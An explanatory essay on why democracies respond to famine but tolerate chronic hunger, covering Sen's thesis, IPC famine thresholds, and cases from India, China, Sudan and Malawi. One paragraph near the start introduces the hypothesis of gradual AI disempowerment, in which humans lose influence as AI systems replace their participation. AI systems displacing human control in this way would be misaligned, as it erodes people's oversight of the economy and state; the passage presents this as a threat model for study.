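# Famine, malnutrition and gradual AI disempowerment: which harms democracies respond to

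## What famine, chronic hunger and electoral accountability mean

Famine and chronic hunger both kill people, but governments seem to fear famine much more. A famine kills a great many people within months, often in one region, where reporters can find them. Chronic hunger adds a little to the death rate every year, across a whole country. The economist Amartya Sen gave the best-known explanation of why a government that would fall over a famine might survive decades of child malnutrition. He argued that voters and newspapers punish a government for famine but let chronic hunger pass. Other researchers have disputed both parts of this explanation. Some of the dispute is over the word "famine", which has a technical meaning as well as an everyday one, and switching between them can change a writer's conclusion.

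### Two kinds of hunger

In *Hunger and Public Action*, Dreze and Sen (1989) distinguished famine from chronic hunger, and the later debate rests on that distinction. For them, famine involves acute starvation and a sharp increase in deaths. Chronic hunger, which they also call endemic hunger, is undernourishment that lasts year after year without a sudden peak. It leaves people weak and often ill, and shortens their lives.

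A country can suffer famine or chronic hunger without the other. Dreze and Sen compare India with China. India's last major famine before they wrote was in Bengal in 1943, four years before independence, and it killed about 3 million people. After independence India averted several threatened famines, but much chronic hunger remained, especially in the countryside. China had done considerably better than India against chronic hunger, but its famine between 1958 and 1961 caused 23 million or 29.5 million excess deaths, according to the two estimates they cite. Famine is therefore not simply a more severe degree of chronic hunger, and a government may be good at preventing one and bad at preventing the other.

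Famine and chronic hunger also need different remedies. Famine relief has to be fast, and Dreze and Sen argue that it often works best through existing systems, for instance by giving victims cash so that private traders bring them food. Chronic hunger leaves time for slower measures such as legal reform or the redistribution of assets. It also has causes besides a lack of food. A child who often has diarrhoea from drinking dirty water, for example, will not absorb all the nutrients in his food. Dreze and Sen therefore group chronic hunger with lasting lack of health care, schooling and clean water under the term "chronic deprivation".

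### When hunger counts as famine

Aid agencies now have a common test for famine, which they lacked when Dreze and Sen wrote. It belongs to the Integrated Food Security Phase Classification (IPC), a system that UN agencies, governments and charities run together. It began in Somalia in 2004, according to the fact sheet of the IPC (2024), and more than 30 countries use it. Analysts sort places into five phases, of which Famine is the last. The current rules, version 3.1, date from 2021, and FEWS NET's *What is the IPC?*, a guide from a famine early-warning service, sets out the thresholds. An area is in Famine when all of these hold:

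- at least 20 per cent of the population have an extreme lack of food;
- at least 30 per cent of young children have acute malnutrition, judged by their weight for their height;
- at least 2 people in every 10,000 die each day.

UN News' *What is famine?* also gives a separate death rate for children under five, 4 per 10,000 a day. In a town of 100,000 people, 2 per 10,000 means 20 deaths a day, and if that went on for a year the town would lose about one resident in fourteen. The IPC's technical manual puts the rate below 0.5 per 10,000 where people have adequate food.

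The term "Famine" applies only to areas. A household in the same condition is classified as in "Catastrophe", and an area can contain many such households without meeting the test for Famine. Analysts classify a Famine "with solid evidence" when they have clear evidence that the area has crossed all three thresholds, and "with reasonable evidence" when they have clear evidence for two and judge that it has probably crossed the third. The IPC's experts only make the classification, and governments or international agencies then declare the famine publicly. A government with reason to fear a declaration may therefore have some say in whether one is made.

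Sudan in 2026 shows how demanding the test is. Surveyors in Um Baru, a locality in North Darfur, found acute malnutrition in 52.9 per cent of young children, far above the 30 per cent line. Yet IPC's *Sudan* (2026), a snapshot from May, put no area of the country in Famine, while it counted around 135,000 people in Catastrophe and 14 areas at risk. Two towns had left the Famine category since the previous analysis, largely because the starving had moved elsewhere. In October, UN News' *Sudan* reported malnutrition rates of 38 and 30.8 per cent in two camps in South Darfur, and the IPC's review committee still had too few surveys for a full analysis. In late November the UN food agencies were again warning of a risk of famine, this time in 13 areas, according to The National's *UN warns of worsening hunger in Middle East due to conflict* (2026). The missing classification could mean that fewer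 people were dying than the threshold requires, or that nobody could get in to count them. The IPC's analysts thought that conditions in the most isolated localities were probably worse than the data indicated.

The way malnutrition is measured is also disputed. In August 2025 the IPC's Famine Review Committee found famine in Gaza Governorate, using measurements of children's upper arms, a quick substitute for weighing and measuring a proper sample. COGAT and Israel's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2025), which speak for a party to the war, called the 15 per cent threshold for arm measurements a misuse. The IPC Famine Review Committee (2025) held in December that arm screening in Gaza probably understated malnutrition. PreventionWeb's *2026 Global report on food crises* (2026), the annual report of a wider group of agencies, also lists famine as confirmed in parts of both Gaza and Sudan during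 2025. Even so, the dispute shows that a famine may not be obvious to all sides at the time.

Two more features of the test matter for politics. It identifies famine late, because people run short of food first, then children lose weight, and deaths come last. According to the IPC's own fact sheet, many people will have died before any declaration. The test also has no minimum size. The IPC's experts found famine in a single camp, Zamzam in North Darfur, in 2024, whereas the Bengal famine killed millions. A claim that a certain kind of government never has famines could therefore mean famines of any size or only those on the scale of Bengal's.

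### Stunting and wasting

The usual evidence of chronic hunger is the size of children. Surveyors weigh and measure them and compare the results with growth standards from the World Health Organization (WHO). A child is stunted if their height is more than two standard deviations below the median for their age, and wasted, or too thin, if their weight is that far below the median for their height.

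Wasting usually comes from recent and severe weight loss, and a child can often regain the weight within weeks with treatment. Stunting builds up over the first years of life through poor food and repeated infection, and most children never fully make up the lost height. It is also hard to see, because a stunted four-year-old looks like a healthy three-year-old, and in a village where most children are stunted he is about as tall as others his age.

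*Levels and trends in child malnutrition* (2025), by UNICEF, WHO and the World Bank Group, estimates that 150.2 million children under five, or 23.2 per cent of the world's total, were stunted in 2024, and 42.8 million, or 6.6 per cent, were wasted. UNICEF Canada, presenting the UN's 2026 hunger report, describes the improvement in both stunting and wasting as marginal.

Wasting is roughly the sign of famine and stunting the sign of chronic hunger, but there are exceptions. FEWS NET notes that acute malnutrition can be high in places without acute food insecurity, since disease also makes children thin. This is one reason the IPC also looks for evidence on food and deaths. As for stunting, Dreze and Sen acknowledge that nutritionists disagree about how far short stature by itself impairs a person. Stunting is still the best available count of children whose early years went badly, and most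 of the evidence on chronic hunger depends on it or on child deaths.

### Excess mortality

Excess mortality means deaths above the number expected from a stated baseline. In a glossary from the Tufts Famine Hackathon, total deaths are baseline deaths plus excess deaths. Suppose a town normally has 4 deaths a day, and 24 a day during a 100-day famine. The excess is 20 deaths a day, or 2,000 in all.

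The difficulty is choosing a baseline. If the town was chronically hungry before the famine, hunger was already causing some of those 4 ordinary daily deaths. Those deaths don't count as excess deaths against a normal year, because the normal year already includes them. Counting them requires another baseline, such as the death rate the same town would have with enough food and a working clinic. If that rate is 3 a day, chronic hunger kills one person a day, which nobody would report as news. Over ten years it kills 3,650 people, compared with 2,000 for the famine.

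These numbers are invented, but real comparisons have the same structure. Any claim that chronic hunger kills more people than famine depends on a judgement about how many would have died in a better-run country, so it helps to look for that judgement before accepting the total.

### Entitlement

In *Hunger and Entitlements* (1987), Sen argues that a shortage of food is often not why people starve, and that we should look at what each person can get hold of. He uses "entitlement" to mean the food and other goods that a person can legally obtain by growing, buying or earning them, or by receiving them from the state.

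A farm labourer might earn enough each day to buy three kilos of rice. If a flood stops the planting, nobody will hire him. If he also has no land or savings, he will go hungry even though the market still has rice at last month's price, because he has nothing to exchange for it.

Something like this happened on a very large scale in Bangladesh in 1974. Sen points out that the famine came when food availability in the country as a whole was at a peak. He argues that a group's ability to get food can fall even when the total supply does not, and that landless labourers are especially exposed because they own almost nothing but their ability to work. Harvests still matter in his account, because a bad one can hit labourers twice, by raising food prices and by destroying farm jobs.

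Sen's approach also changes what people can ask of a government. A government cannot make it rain, but it can restore a labourer's entitlement to food by offering him paid work on a road or unemployment benefit, even if no more food is grown. Dreze and Sen similarly argue that without unemployment insurance, the mass unemployment of the early 1980s would have brought widespread hunger to Western Europe and North America. Once hunger depends on measures like these, voters have grounds for blaming whoever failed to take them.

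### Electoral accountability

Electoral accountability is the control that voters have over a government because they can reward or remove it for what it has done. Voters can decide whether to keep the people in office by looking at how things went under them, without understanding food policy or believing anyone's promises.

Even for this modest task, she has to notice the harm and connect it to the government. Both steps are fairly easy when hundreds of labourers starve in one district in one season, provided that the press is free to report it and relief is clearly some official's job. Both are much harder with stunting. She may see nothing wrong with a short child, or may attribute the child's height to illness or the family's poverty, and the government whose clinics and water pipes might have helped may have left office years before.

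A government that expects voters to punish it for a famine at the next election will try to prevent one. Where accountability works best, researchers therefore see neither famine nor punishment. Counting the governments that lost office after mass starvation would miss most of the effect, so they have to compare countries, regions or periods in which the pressure on politicians differed.

An acute harm has a clear onset and a visible peak, while a chronic harm persists or accumulates without either. Famine is the standard example of an acute harm, and child stunting of a chronic one. Food analysts use "acute" differently, to describe how severe a shortage is at a given moment, whatever its duration, so the IPC can classify the same people as acutely food insecure for years on end. The question of which harms voters will punish also applies beyond hunger, to problems such as pollution and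 slow industrial decline.

Gradual disempowerment is the hypothesis that people will lose influence over the economy, culture and the state step by step, without a sudden takeover, as AI systems replace their participation. For example, an employer might stop hiring for one kind of job, then another, while a ministry hands more of its decisions to software. Each step may be convenient and need not look like a disaster at the time. If the hypothesis is right, the loss would resemble chronic hunger more than famine. Voters who would vote out a government over a visible AI catastrophe might tolerate the gradual loss, as Sen argues they tolerate stunting.

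## Sen's view that democracies prevent famine but tolerate chronic hunger

Sen argues that a government that has to win elections, answer an opposition and put up with a free press has a strong incentive to stop a famine before it kills many people, and can usually afford to. It has no comparable incentive to act on chronic hunger. His argument doesn't depend on politicians being kind or the country having plenty of food.

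He based this view mainly on India's success in averting famines after independence in 1947. Sen (1987), in *Africa and India*, compared India with African countries that had suffered recent famines, and rejected the explanation that India simply grew more food. In 1983 India had 2,115 calories a day for each person, slightly less than Sudan (2,122) or Ethiopia (2,162). If India had no more to eat than these countries, its success must have come from how people got food, and particularly from what the government did when people lost their incomes.

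### How the wording changed

Sen made the claim more boldly over the years. In a December 1982 essay for The New York Review of Books, he wrote about India and about "major" famines. He thought that even a fraction of the deaths in China's famine would have caused uproar in India's newspapers and parliament, and that the government would almost certainly have had to resign. He was just as firm that India's political system permits chronic hunger as long as it happens quietly: "Persistent orderly hunger does not upset the system."

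In 1989 Dreze and Sen were writing mostly about India, where they thought any government would find it extremely hard to get away with ignoring the first signs of famine. By 1998 Sen had extended the claim to the whole world, writing in the Los Angeles Times that no "substantial famine" had ever occurred in a country with a democratic government and a relatively free press. His conditions were that the country is independent, holds regular elections, has opposition parties and lets newspapers question government policy.

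The best-known version, in *Development as Freedom* (1999), drops the word "substantial". Massing (2003), in *Does Democracy Avert Famine?*, quotes Sen as ruling out a famine of any size, at any time, in "a functioning democracy". This version is easier to remember than the earlier ones but also much easier to refute, since one small famine in one democracy would disprove it. And if defenders could use the famine itself as evidence that the democracy wasn't functioning, no famine could count against the claim. The 1998 conditions are more useful because we can check whether a country meets them without knowing whether anyone starved there. The version most worth testing is therefore that countries meeting those conditions don't have large famines, and that fear of the political consequences is a main reason why.

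### From a news report to relief

The process starts when reporters find people starving in some district, perhaps only a few, and their reports alert the national government early. Sen thought an active press might be the best early-warning system a country could have.

China's famine during the Great Leap Forward, Mao's campaign of forced industrial and agricultural change, shows how badly a government can misjudge its food supply without democracy. Local officials exaggerated their harvests and were afraid to report trouble. According to research that Dreze and Sen cite, the national leaders believed in 1959–60 that they had 100 million tonnes more grain than they did. The state took 28 per cent of the 1959 harvest, up from 17 per cent in 1957, and raised net grain exports to 4.2 million tonnes while people in the villages starved. Mao said in 1962 that "without democracy you have no understanding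 of what is happening down below", although he was not proposing elections.

But ignorance can't be the whole explanation. In *The Ripple that Drowns?*, the economic historian Ó Gráda (2007) points out that at a party conference in July 1959, the leaders ignored evidence of the disaster and turned on the defence minister who had raised it. At least some of the information reached them, but they didn't have to act on it.

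In Sen's account, opposition parties supply that pressure. In India, he says, they have tended to make an issue of a threatened famine once newspapers have reported it. Ministers then face hostile questions in parliament and may lose the next election. Dreze and Sen add that most parties need the rural vote, so the people at risk have some power of their own.

British India had a relief system but not this political pressure. After a commission reported in 1880, the colonial administration drew up Famine Codes, which told local officials how to recognise a famine and what relief to provide. The Codes worked fairly well when officials applied them in time, but nothing obliged anyone to declare a famine. In 1943 the governor of Bengal told the viceroy that he had not declared one because he would then have had to provide the relief. *The Statesman*, a British-owned newspaper in Calcutta, began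 its campaigning editorials that October, about five months into the famine. The relief that followed was weak and late, but Sen gives the press much of the credit for it. In *Food and Freedom* (1987), he describes India's opposition parties and relatively free press after independence as the "political triggering mechanism" that the Codes had lacked.

Famine had already become rare in India under colonial rule, which is awkward for Sen's argument. Dreze (1988), in *Famine Prevention in India*, lists few famines between 1901 and 1943, and says that they became much less frequent in the first half of the century even though food production per head was falling. That is good evidence against the food explanation, but the Famine Codes, and perhaps economic changes such as the railways, may account for much of the decline. Democracy's contribution would then be to make relief dependable, so that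 a governor could no longer decide to leave the Codes unused. This is a smaller role than people often claim for democracy when they cite Sen, though some 3 million people died in Bengal after a decision of that kind.

Political pressure can prevent famine partly because even poor countries can usually afford relief. Famine tends to strike particular occupations, above all landless labourers, and often only part of a country, so the government has to replace only some of the victims' income for some months. Dreze calls India's relief system "very extensive and expensive", but it still costs far less than providing decent food and health care for everyone who is chronically hungry.

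### The Maharashtra drought of 1970–73

Dreze's main example of successful relief is Maharashtra, a state in western India that had just over 50 million people in the early 1970s. Most of the state had three years of drought in a row. In 1972–73 the state produced 51 kilograms of cereals per person, less than a third of what an average Indian ate in a year. The Sahel, the dry belt south of the Sahara, had a famine at about the same time, even though in 1973 it produced nearly three times as much cereal per person as Maharashtra.

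The drought left farm labourers without wages, and the state government responded by hiring them for public works. At the peak it employed nearly 5 million people, about one in ten of the state's population, and over the worst twelve months it provided almost a billion days of work. In most villages in the worst-hit districts, relief wages made up more than half of all income. People who couldn't work and had no able-bodied relatives could also receive help.

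The government mostly paid these workers in cash and relied heavily on private traders to bring in grain for them to buy. Without such wages, grain may even leave a starving area. Sen's examples are Ireland, which sent food to England in the 1840s, and the Ethiopian province of Wollo, which sent it to Addis Ababa and Asmara in 1973. In both cases, buyers elsewhere had more money.

To do this in Maharashtra, the traders had to evade India's restrictions on moving grain between states. The relief programme succeeded partly because these restrictions failed and traders brought in large amounts anyway. Dreze and Sen calculate that if officials had enforced the restrictions, and the government had sent no more food of its own, the state's consumption could have fallen by as much as 40 per cent.

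Paying people to work also helps to select who gets relief. Officials can't investigate the circumstances of millions of applicants, but few people who have any alternative will do hard labour for a bare subsistence wage. Sen admits that there is something perverse about making people dig when they are short of calories. Paying in cash also risks pushing up food prices for anyone left out of the scheme, so it mattered that Maharashtra offered work, though imperfectly, to nearly everyone who asked. The government can also hold prices down by selling grain from its stocks, as it did on a large scale in the drought of 1987–88, when grain prices rose by less than 10 per cent.

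Household surveys from ten of Maharashtra's drought districts show who went without. The figures are kilograms of cereals per person per month.

| Households | 1967–68 (normal year) | 1972–73 (drought) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large cultivators | 15.6 | 12.8 | −18% |
| Small cultivators | 13.4 | 11.1 | −17% |
| Farm labourers | 14.5 | 11.5 | −21% |
| Industrial workers | 13.2 | 12.0 | −9% |
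| All households | 14.0 | 11.7 | −16% |

Farm labourers in Maharashtra lost only slightly more than other groups, whereas in the Bihar crisis of 1966–67 they bore most of the hardship. Relief wages allowed Maharashtra's labourers to compete with richer households for the available grain, so the richer households ate less. Dreze found very little sign of starvation deaths, higher mortality or mass migration to other states. By 1973–74 average consumption was almost back to normal.

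Politicians were under pressure. Members of the state legislature asked 696 questions about the drought in 1973 alone, and the newspapers were often sharply critical. The relief workers also organised, and in May 1973 a strike by 1.5 million of them won a rise in wages. One labourer said the authorities "would let us die" if they thought the workers would keep quiet.

This case is strong evidence that cash relief can prevent mass starvation even after a terrible harvest. It is weaker evidence about why the government acted, because we can't observe what the same government would have done with no opposition and no strikes. Dreze also warns that Maharashtra is not representative and that its relief effort was among India's most successful. He writes that even successful relief does little more than keep people "barely alive".

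### Why chronic hunger brings no such response

Many labourers still go hungry after a drought ends. In 1982 Sen estimated that at least a third of rural Indians regularly went to bed hungry. They were largely the same class of people whom the government would rush to save in a famine. They had the same votes and the same newspapers in either case, so it isn't obvious why politicians should worry about famine but not about chronic hunger.

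Democracies tolerate chronic hunger partly because it gives reporters no event to report, and its extra deaths are visible mainly in statistics. Sen observed that even a few deaths from starvation get immediate attention from the Indian media, while the far larger number from chronic hunger hardly ever do. Chronic hunger doesn't show up in the market either, because people who can't afford food don't add to demand. A country can therefore be "self-sufficient" in grain while many of its people are underfed.

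It is also hard to assign blame for chronic hunger. If labourers are starving in a district, an opposition politician can ask why the relief works haven't opened and which minister is responsible. But a child's stunting can't be traced to a particular week when somebody failed to act, and the opposition may itself have been in power for some of the years of neglect.

Famine can also be relieved faster than chronic hunger. A government can open relief works within weeks and close them when the rains return, whereas clinics, water supplies and schools take years to build and need permanent funding. Much of their benefit will come after the next election. But Sen thought India could afford to do more. He pointed to Sri Lanka, which had a similar income per head and political system and had distributed free or subsidised rice since 1942. Life expectancy was about 66 there and 52 in India. The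 food subsidies had cost Sri Lanka no more than 5 per cent of its national income, and Sen reckoned that India could match this for less than one year's economic growth.

If the money was available, something else must explain the neglect. In 1982, Sen attributed it to the elite that ran India. He meant a broad class that included civil servants, commercial farmers, office workers and small landowners, and he noted that it supplied most of the leaders of every party from far left to far right. This elite would not tolerate a famine, but it gave low priority to ending chronic hunger.

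This differs somewhat from the electoral explanation, in which governments act because they fear voters, so the victims' votes should matter a good deal. Here, governments act because an influential elite finds a particular kind of suffering intolerable. Sen tends not to separate the two explanations, and both are probably partly right. But the second better explains why the same labourers get help in one year and not in another. It also implies that elections may not be enough to save a group whose deaths would not trouble that elite.

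### India and China

India's record alone can't separate the effect of democracy from that of independence, because the two arrived almost together. Sen's later book *The Idea of Justice* addresses this by comparing India with China, according to an excerpt from a book about him published in ThePrint, an Indian news site. China was also independent in 1958, but it had no opposition parties, free press or parliament open to dissent, and it suffered the largest famine on record.

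Dreze and Sen give estimates of 16.5 to 29.5 million excess deaths for that famine. The official death rates imply about 15 million, but many deaths went unrecorded, and researchers who try to allow for this get much higher totals. Ó Gráda considers 25 million as plausible as 15 million. Any of these figures would support Sen's claim that democracies prevent famine.

For the second half, Dreze and Sen compare the two countries in an ordinary year. They take the difference between India's and China's death rates and apply it to India's population in 1986:

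- India had 12 deaths per 1,000 people and China had 7, a difference of 5 per 1,000.
- India had 781 million people, and 5 per 1,000 of that is about 3.9 million extra deaths a year.
- 29.5 million divided by 3.9 million is about 7.6 years.

So India's higher ordinary death rate led to more deaths every eight years or so than China's famine did, even on the highest estimate of the famine's toll. On the lowest estimate, this took just over four years. Sen's other calculations give similar results, with 3.8 million extra deaths a year in *Food and Freedom* and 3.3 million when he uses the 1981 census.

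The 3.9 million figure is startling, but the arithmetic is right. It is the number of deaths India would have avoided in a year if it had had China's death rate. China's rate was low because of what its government had done for public health. China had more than twice as many doctors per person as India and nearly three times as many nurses, spread more evenly across the country, and it distributed food much more widely. Many of the 3.9 million deaths were therefore due to lack of medical care rather than hunger. The calculation also doesn't show that India would have had China's level of medical care if it had given up elections.

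Comparing India with countries other than China makes this clearer. *Food and Freedom* gives figures for 1985 that include Sri Lanka, which held elections, and Oman, an absolute monarchy. Sri Lanka did about as well as China, with a life expectancy of 70 against China's 69, and in each country about 50 in every 1,000 children died before the age of five. Oman was some 25 times richer per head than India, yet its life expectancy was 54 against India's 56, and its child mortality was higher. If Dreze and Sen had compared India with Oman, the democracy would have done slightly better. A comparison with Sri Lanka would have shown a gap nearly as large as the one with China, even though India and Sri Lanka both held elections.

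The calculation also has technical weaknesses. It measures the famine against China's own earlier death rate, but measures India against another country. If China were also measured against another country, many of its ordinary deaths in the 1950s would count as excess deaths. The gap between India and China was also unusually wide in the 1980s. Life expectancy was similar in both countries in the early 1950s, at a little above 40, so we can't multiply 3.9 million by all the years since independence. Finally, crude death rates depend partly on how old a population is, and Dreze and Sen don't adjust for this here. The difference in life expectancy, which avoids that problem, confirms that India was far behind.

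The famine side of the comparison also reflects more than politics. Ó Gráda emphasises China's poverty. On the estimates he uses, its income per head in 1950 was lower than that of every African country in 1980 except Chad, and lower than India's in the early 1940s. He finds that income and the size of the harvest loss together account for over two-fifths of the variation in excess mortality between provinces. He still holds the government responsible for many millions of deaths. Maharashtra managed with far less grain per head than China had, but it could buy from neighbouring Indian states. A whole country short of grain has to import it, which China hardly tried to do until 1961.

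Dreze and Sen attribute China's health record to its leaders' ideological commitments, which could change, so they don't treat it as an argument for dictatorship. The share of rural communities with cooperative health insurance was 90 per cent in 1977, before the economic reforms of 1979, and about 34 per cent in 1985. The reported death rate rose for several years after the reforms, though better recording may explain some of the rise. In *Amartya Sen on China and India* (2013), Sen says that the government didn't start correcting the mistake at full speed until 2004. He says that an authoritarian system can act quickly if its leaders are intelligent and humane, but that there is no guarantee they will be.

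The comparison shows only that a country can have elections, a free press and no large famines for decades, and still let millions of people die each year whom a country of similar income would have kept alive. That is enough to support the second half of Sen's view, because he claims that elections don't guarantee action on chronic hunger, not that they cause the neglect.

### What Sen thought chronic hunger would need

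In *Africa and India*, Sen saw a considerable opportunity for the press and the opposition to do more about chronic hunger, and he never said that voters were incapable of caring about it. Two years later, he and Dreze wrote that journalists would have to turn chronic deprivation into news, and politicians would have to make it a major subject of conflict between the parties. They thought both tasks were inherently harder than for famine, and largely beyond what Indian journalists and politicians normally did. But they saw some signs of change and hoped the public would push it along.

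In *Amartya Sen on China and India*, more than twenty years later, Sen says that the question for India is which issues get "dramatised and politicised". He explains that famine became political at once because it was central to how Indians saw British rule, which had begun with one famine and ended with another. This qualifies the earlier account, in which famine alarms governments mainly because it is so visible. Indian politicians also inherited decades of nationalist argument about famine, which another democracy might not have. Someone would have to build a comparable argument about chronic hunger, and Sen warns that this is slow work in a democracy, "because you have to convince everyone".

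## The view that democracy does not reliably prevent famine

Sen's critics have mostly answered his claim about famine by naming countries where people seem to have died of famine despite competitive elections and newspapers that could criticise the government. Their examples are India in 1966–67, Sudan in 1988, Malawi in 2002, Niger in 2005 and Nigeria in 2016. None of these is a clear counterexample, because in some we don't know how many people died, and in others the democracy was weak or at war with part of its own population. But the governments failed for different reasons, and those reasons help to explain whom elections protect.

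### Bihar, 1966–67

Dreze and Sen count the drought in Bihar, a poor state in northern India with about 50 million people, as a famine that India averted. Myhrvold-Hanssen (2003), in *Democracy, News Media, and Famine Prevention*, argues that a famine did occur by Sen's own criteria, which include a sudden collapse in what people eat and a wide gap between social groups. One survey found that average intake in several parts of Bihar fell from 2,200 calories a day to nearly 1,200 between 1966 and 1967. Another survey reported a higher average of 1,450 in the worst-hit areas, where farm labourers got 1,210 and cultivators 1,840.

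People in Bihar undoubtedly went hungry, but how many died is much less certain. Officials recorded 13.9 deaths per 1,000 people in 1967, when about 10 would have been normal. *Famine Mortality, Rational Political Inactivity, and International Food Aid* (Plümper and Neumayer, 2007) cites official data that imply an excess of 1 death per 1,000 in 1966 and 3.5 in 1967. In a state of 50 million, that is 50,000 extra deaths in the first year and 175,000 in the second. India registered deaths so poorly that the demographers Tim Dyson and Arup Maharatna thought these totals could neither establish a large death toll nor rule one out. They had more confidence in the figures for infants, whose death rate rose more in the districts with the worst drought. Even Dreze, who wrote so favourably about relief in Maharashtra, saw "precious little evidence" for the boast that nobody in Bihar had starved.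 Some people probably died of famine there, but the number could be far below the official figures or somewhat above them.

The politics didn't go as Sen's account predicts either. Plümper and Neumayer draw here on a study by the political scientist Paul Brass. The Congress party ran both the national and state governments, but the national government regarded Bihar's ministers as incompetent and at first refused to accept that the crisis was severe. The state government refused to declare a famine before an election, which it lost. Its successors declared one on 20 April 1967. The approaching election may therefore have delayed relief, since declaring a famine would have meant admitting to voters how bad things were. Democracy could also be said to have worked, but slowly, because voters replaced a government that wouldn't act with one that would. But Congress lost several other states in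 the same year, so the drought may not have decided the result.

About 2.5 million tons of grain eventually reached the affected districts, half of what the state had asked for, and most of it came from the United States. India could have moved more of its own grain. In August 1967 rice cost 288 rupees per 100 kilograms in Bihar and less than 90 in Punjab, a gap Myhrvold-Hanssen blames on the ban on trading grain between states. Traders evaded a similar ban in Maharashtra a few years later. Lifting the ban would have cost the treasury very little, but it would have raised prices for voters in Punjab, who weren't starving.

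### When doing nothing wins votes

Plümper and Neumayer built a general theory on this conflict of interests. People who aren't hungry have to pay for relief. If a government buys grain in the unaffected districts, consumers there pay more for food. If it lets in cheap imports, farmers lose income, and if it hires people for public works, it has to raise taxes or borrow. A government that cares only about staying in power will either act or stand by, whichever loses it less support.

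Suppose, for illustration, that a drought hits 5 per cent of voters. If the government does nothing, it will lose all of them and another 4 per cent who live elsewhere but sympathise. If relief would raise food prices enough to lose it 10 per cent of voters in other districts, the government keeps more votes by doing nothing. If the drought hits 15 per cent of voters instead, the government keeps more votes by providing relief. This is why, under the theory, small groups are in most danger. It is also why American grain was so useful to India's government, because free food from abroad doesn't immediately raise anybody's prices or taxes.

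Dictators face the same choice but need the support of fewer people, so they can compensate the landowners and officials whose incomes have suffered and let everyone else starve. An elected government usually has too many affected voters to compensate one by one, so if it acts at all, it tends to provide relief that anyone in the area can get. Plümper and Neumayer therefore claim that a democratic response, when it comes, reaches more of the people who need it. They don't claim that democracies always respond more often than autocracies.

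The weakest part of the theory is the assumption that relief costs enough to lose many votes. *Sen on famines and democracy* (Daniel, 2005), a post on the blog Crooked Timber, sets out Sen's view of the cost. Even a very bad famine rarely kills a tenth of the population. The poorest tenth may consume only 3 per cent of national income in an ordinary year, and because a famine removes only part of that consumption, a government might restore it for about 1.5 per cent. Relief costs less if the drought hits fewer people. It is hard to see why a small relief programme in one district should turn a tenth of the electorate against the government. In Bihar, rivalry between politicians seems to have mattered at least as much as the interests of people who would have had to pay.

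But the theory is probably right that much depends on the sympathy of people who aren't at risk. A commenter on Daniel's post observed that if 90 per cent of a population doesn't care that 10 per cent is starving, elections won't make the government act. Sen assumes that people do care, and that newspapers will report the starvation. This may be a good assumption about Indians and famine, but it need not hold in every democracy.

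The political scientist Dan Banik found that this sympathy has limits even in India. In *Starvation and India's Democracy* (2007), he studied Kalahandi and Purulia, two poor districts in eastern India where people kept dying of starvation in years not considered famine years. The deaths were scattered, with only a few at a time. Newspapers reported them, especially in Kalahandi, but officials could attribute each death to an illness because starving people are usually also ill. Sen is right that even a few starvation deaths get attention from the Indian press, but Banik's work suggests that attention isn't enough when the deaths are too few and too remote to threaten a government's majority.

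### Victims who counted for less

Sudan in 1988 is the hardest of the five cases for Sen's account because the famine was so large. Plümper and Neumayer use a figure of about 250,000 deaths. Sudan had an elected parliament and a fairly free press, but the famine was in the south, where the government was fighting a civil war. According to Myhrvold-Hanssen, southerners had too few seats in the National Assembly and the newspapers largely ignored them. A government in this position can't win many votes by feeding people who support the rebels, and its own supporters may even approve if it doesn't. Plümper and Neumayer's theory allows for this. It is harder to explain on Sen's account, which relies on journalists and opposition politicians to take up the victims' cause.

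Alex de Waal, who has studied famine in Sudan since the 1980s, compared famines with ratings of free expression in the World Peace Foundation's *Famine in the Dark* (2025). Very few famines struck countries that scored above their region's average, and he found that all of these except southern Sudan's killed fewer than 100,000 people each. He suggests that when people starved under governments that tolerated criticism, they were often minorities with little political influence. Researchers have argued the same about India and Niger.

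*The Malawi 2002 Famine* (Rubin 2008) recounts that during Niger's famine in 2005, the elected president, Mamadou Tandja, told BBC reporters that his people "look well-fed". Reports of hunger had therefore reached him, and voters could in principle have punished him, but he still found it worthwhile to deny the famine. Ó Gráda believes that public action, food aid and ordinary trade tended to hold down the number of deaths in crises like Niger's. If so, people in Niger owed some of their protection to traders and foreign donors rather than to their president's fear of the voters.

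The Islamist group Boko Haram did more than the government to cause the 2016 famine in north-eastern Nigeria, by destroying farms and food supplies and blocking aid. But Raffael Hueberli, writing for the World Peace Foundation in July 2025, also blames the Nigerian state for a late response that led to thousands of deaths. The army controlled journalists' access to the region, and the people living there had little influence over federal decisions. Nigerians elsewhere had a fairly open press and had voted out a president the year before, but much of this would have been of little use to families in besieged towns.

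### Malawi, where the government wanted to act

Malawi in 2002 doesn't fit this pattern. People starved even though the government admitted the problem early and seems to have worried about voters much as Sen would expect.

Floods in early 2001 cut the maize harvest by about 30 per cent in a country where maize supplied more than 60 per cent of people's calories. The price of maize then rose very quickly by 340 per cent. People ate boiled green bananas and added sawdust to their flour. Estimates of the death toll vary enormously. The development researcher Stephen Devereux and a colleague estimated 300 to 500 excess deaths. Devereux elsewhere suggested 1,000 to 3,000, and in 2007 he and Zoltan Tiba extrapolated from village surveys to estimate 46,000 to 85,000 hunger-related deaths. The last estimate isn't directly comparable, because it may include people who would have died in a normal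 year.

UN agencies also surveyed some of the worst communities in the worst districts. They found 1.9 deaths per 10,000 people a day between October 2001 and March 2002, and 1.96 over the following six months, with 3.9 among young children. The IPC's current thresholds for Famine are 2 for the whole population and 4 for young children. Even in these places, chosen because they were so bad, death rates were therefore just below the thresholds, although particular villages may well have passed them. Rubin still calls it a famine, with excess deaths in the thousands, and that seems fair in the everyday sense of the word.

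Malawi was a young but real democracy. Five international observers judged the 1999 election substantially free and fair. The president won with 52 per cent of the vote, and his opponents challenged the result in court and lost. The country soon had more than 20 newspapers. The state controlled the main radio stations, and supporters of the ruling party beat up journalists who criticised the president's attempt to extend his time in office, but Rubin found no sign that news of the famine was censored. Ministers asked donors for help in August 2001, several months before the famine was at its worst. A former deputy agriculture minister said openly that the government would struggle to win votes in 2004 if it handled the crisis badly.

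Malawi's government had no grain and very little money. Donors, including the World Bank and the IMF, had advised it to reduce its reserve from 175,000 tons of maize to about 60,000, partly to repay a debt. By the summer of 2001 the reserve was empty, because people with political connections had bought much of it cheaply, some of them to resell once prices rose. More than 40 per cent of the government's budget came from aid, and donors were now withholding it because of overspending and corruption. The IMF withheld $47 million. Some donors also believed that Malawians could eat cassava instead of maize, because they relied on official crop figures that turned out to be far too high.

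Rubin compares this with 1992, when the dictator Hastings Banda still ruled Malawi. The 1992 drought was much worse, cutting the maize harvest by about 60 per cent, and reserves were also low, but there was no famine. Malawi imported 347,000 tons of maize in 1992 and only 10,000 in 2002, and it received nearly five times as much food aid in 1992.

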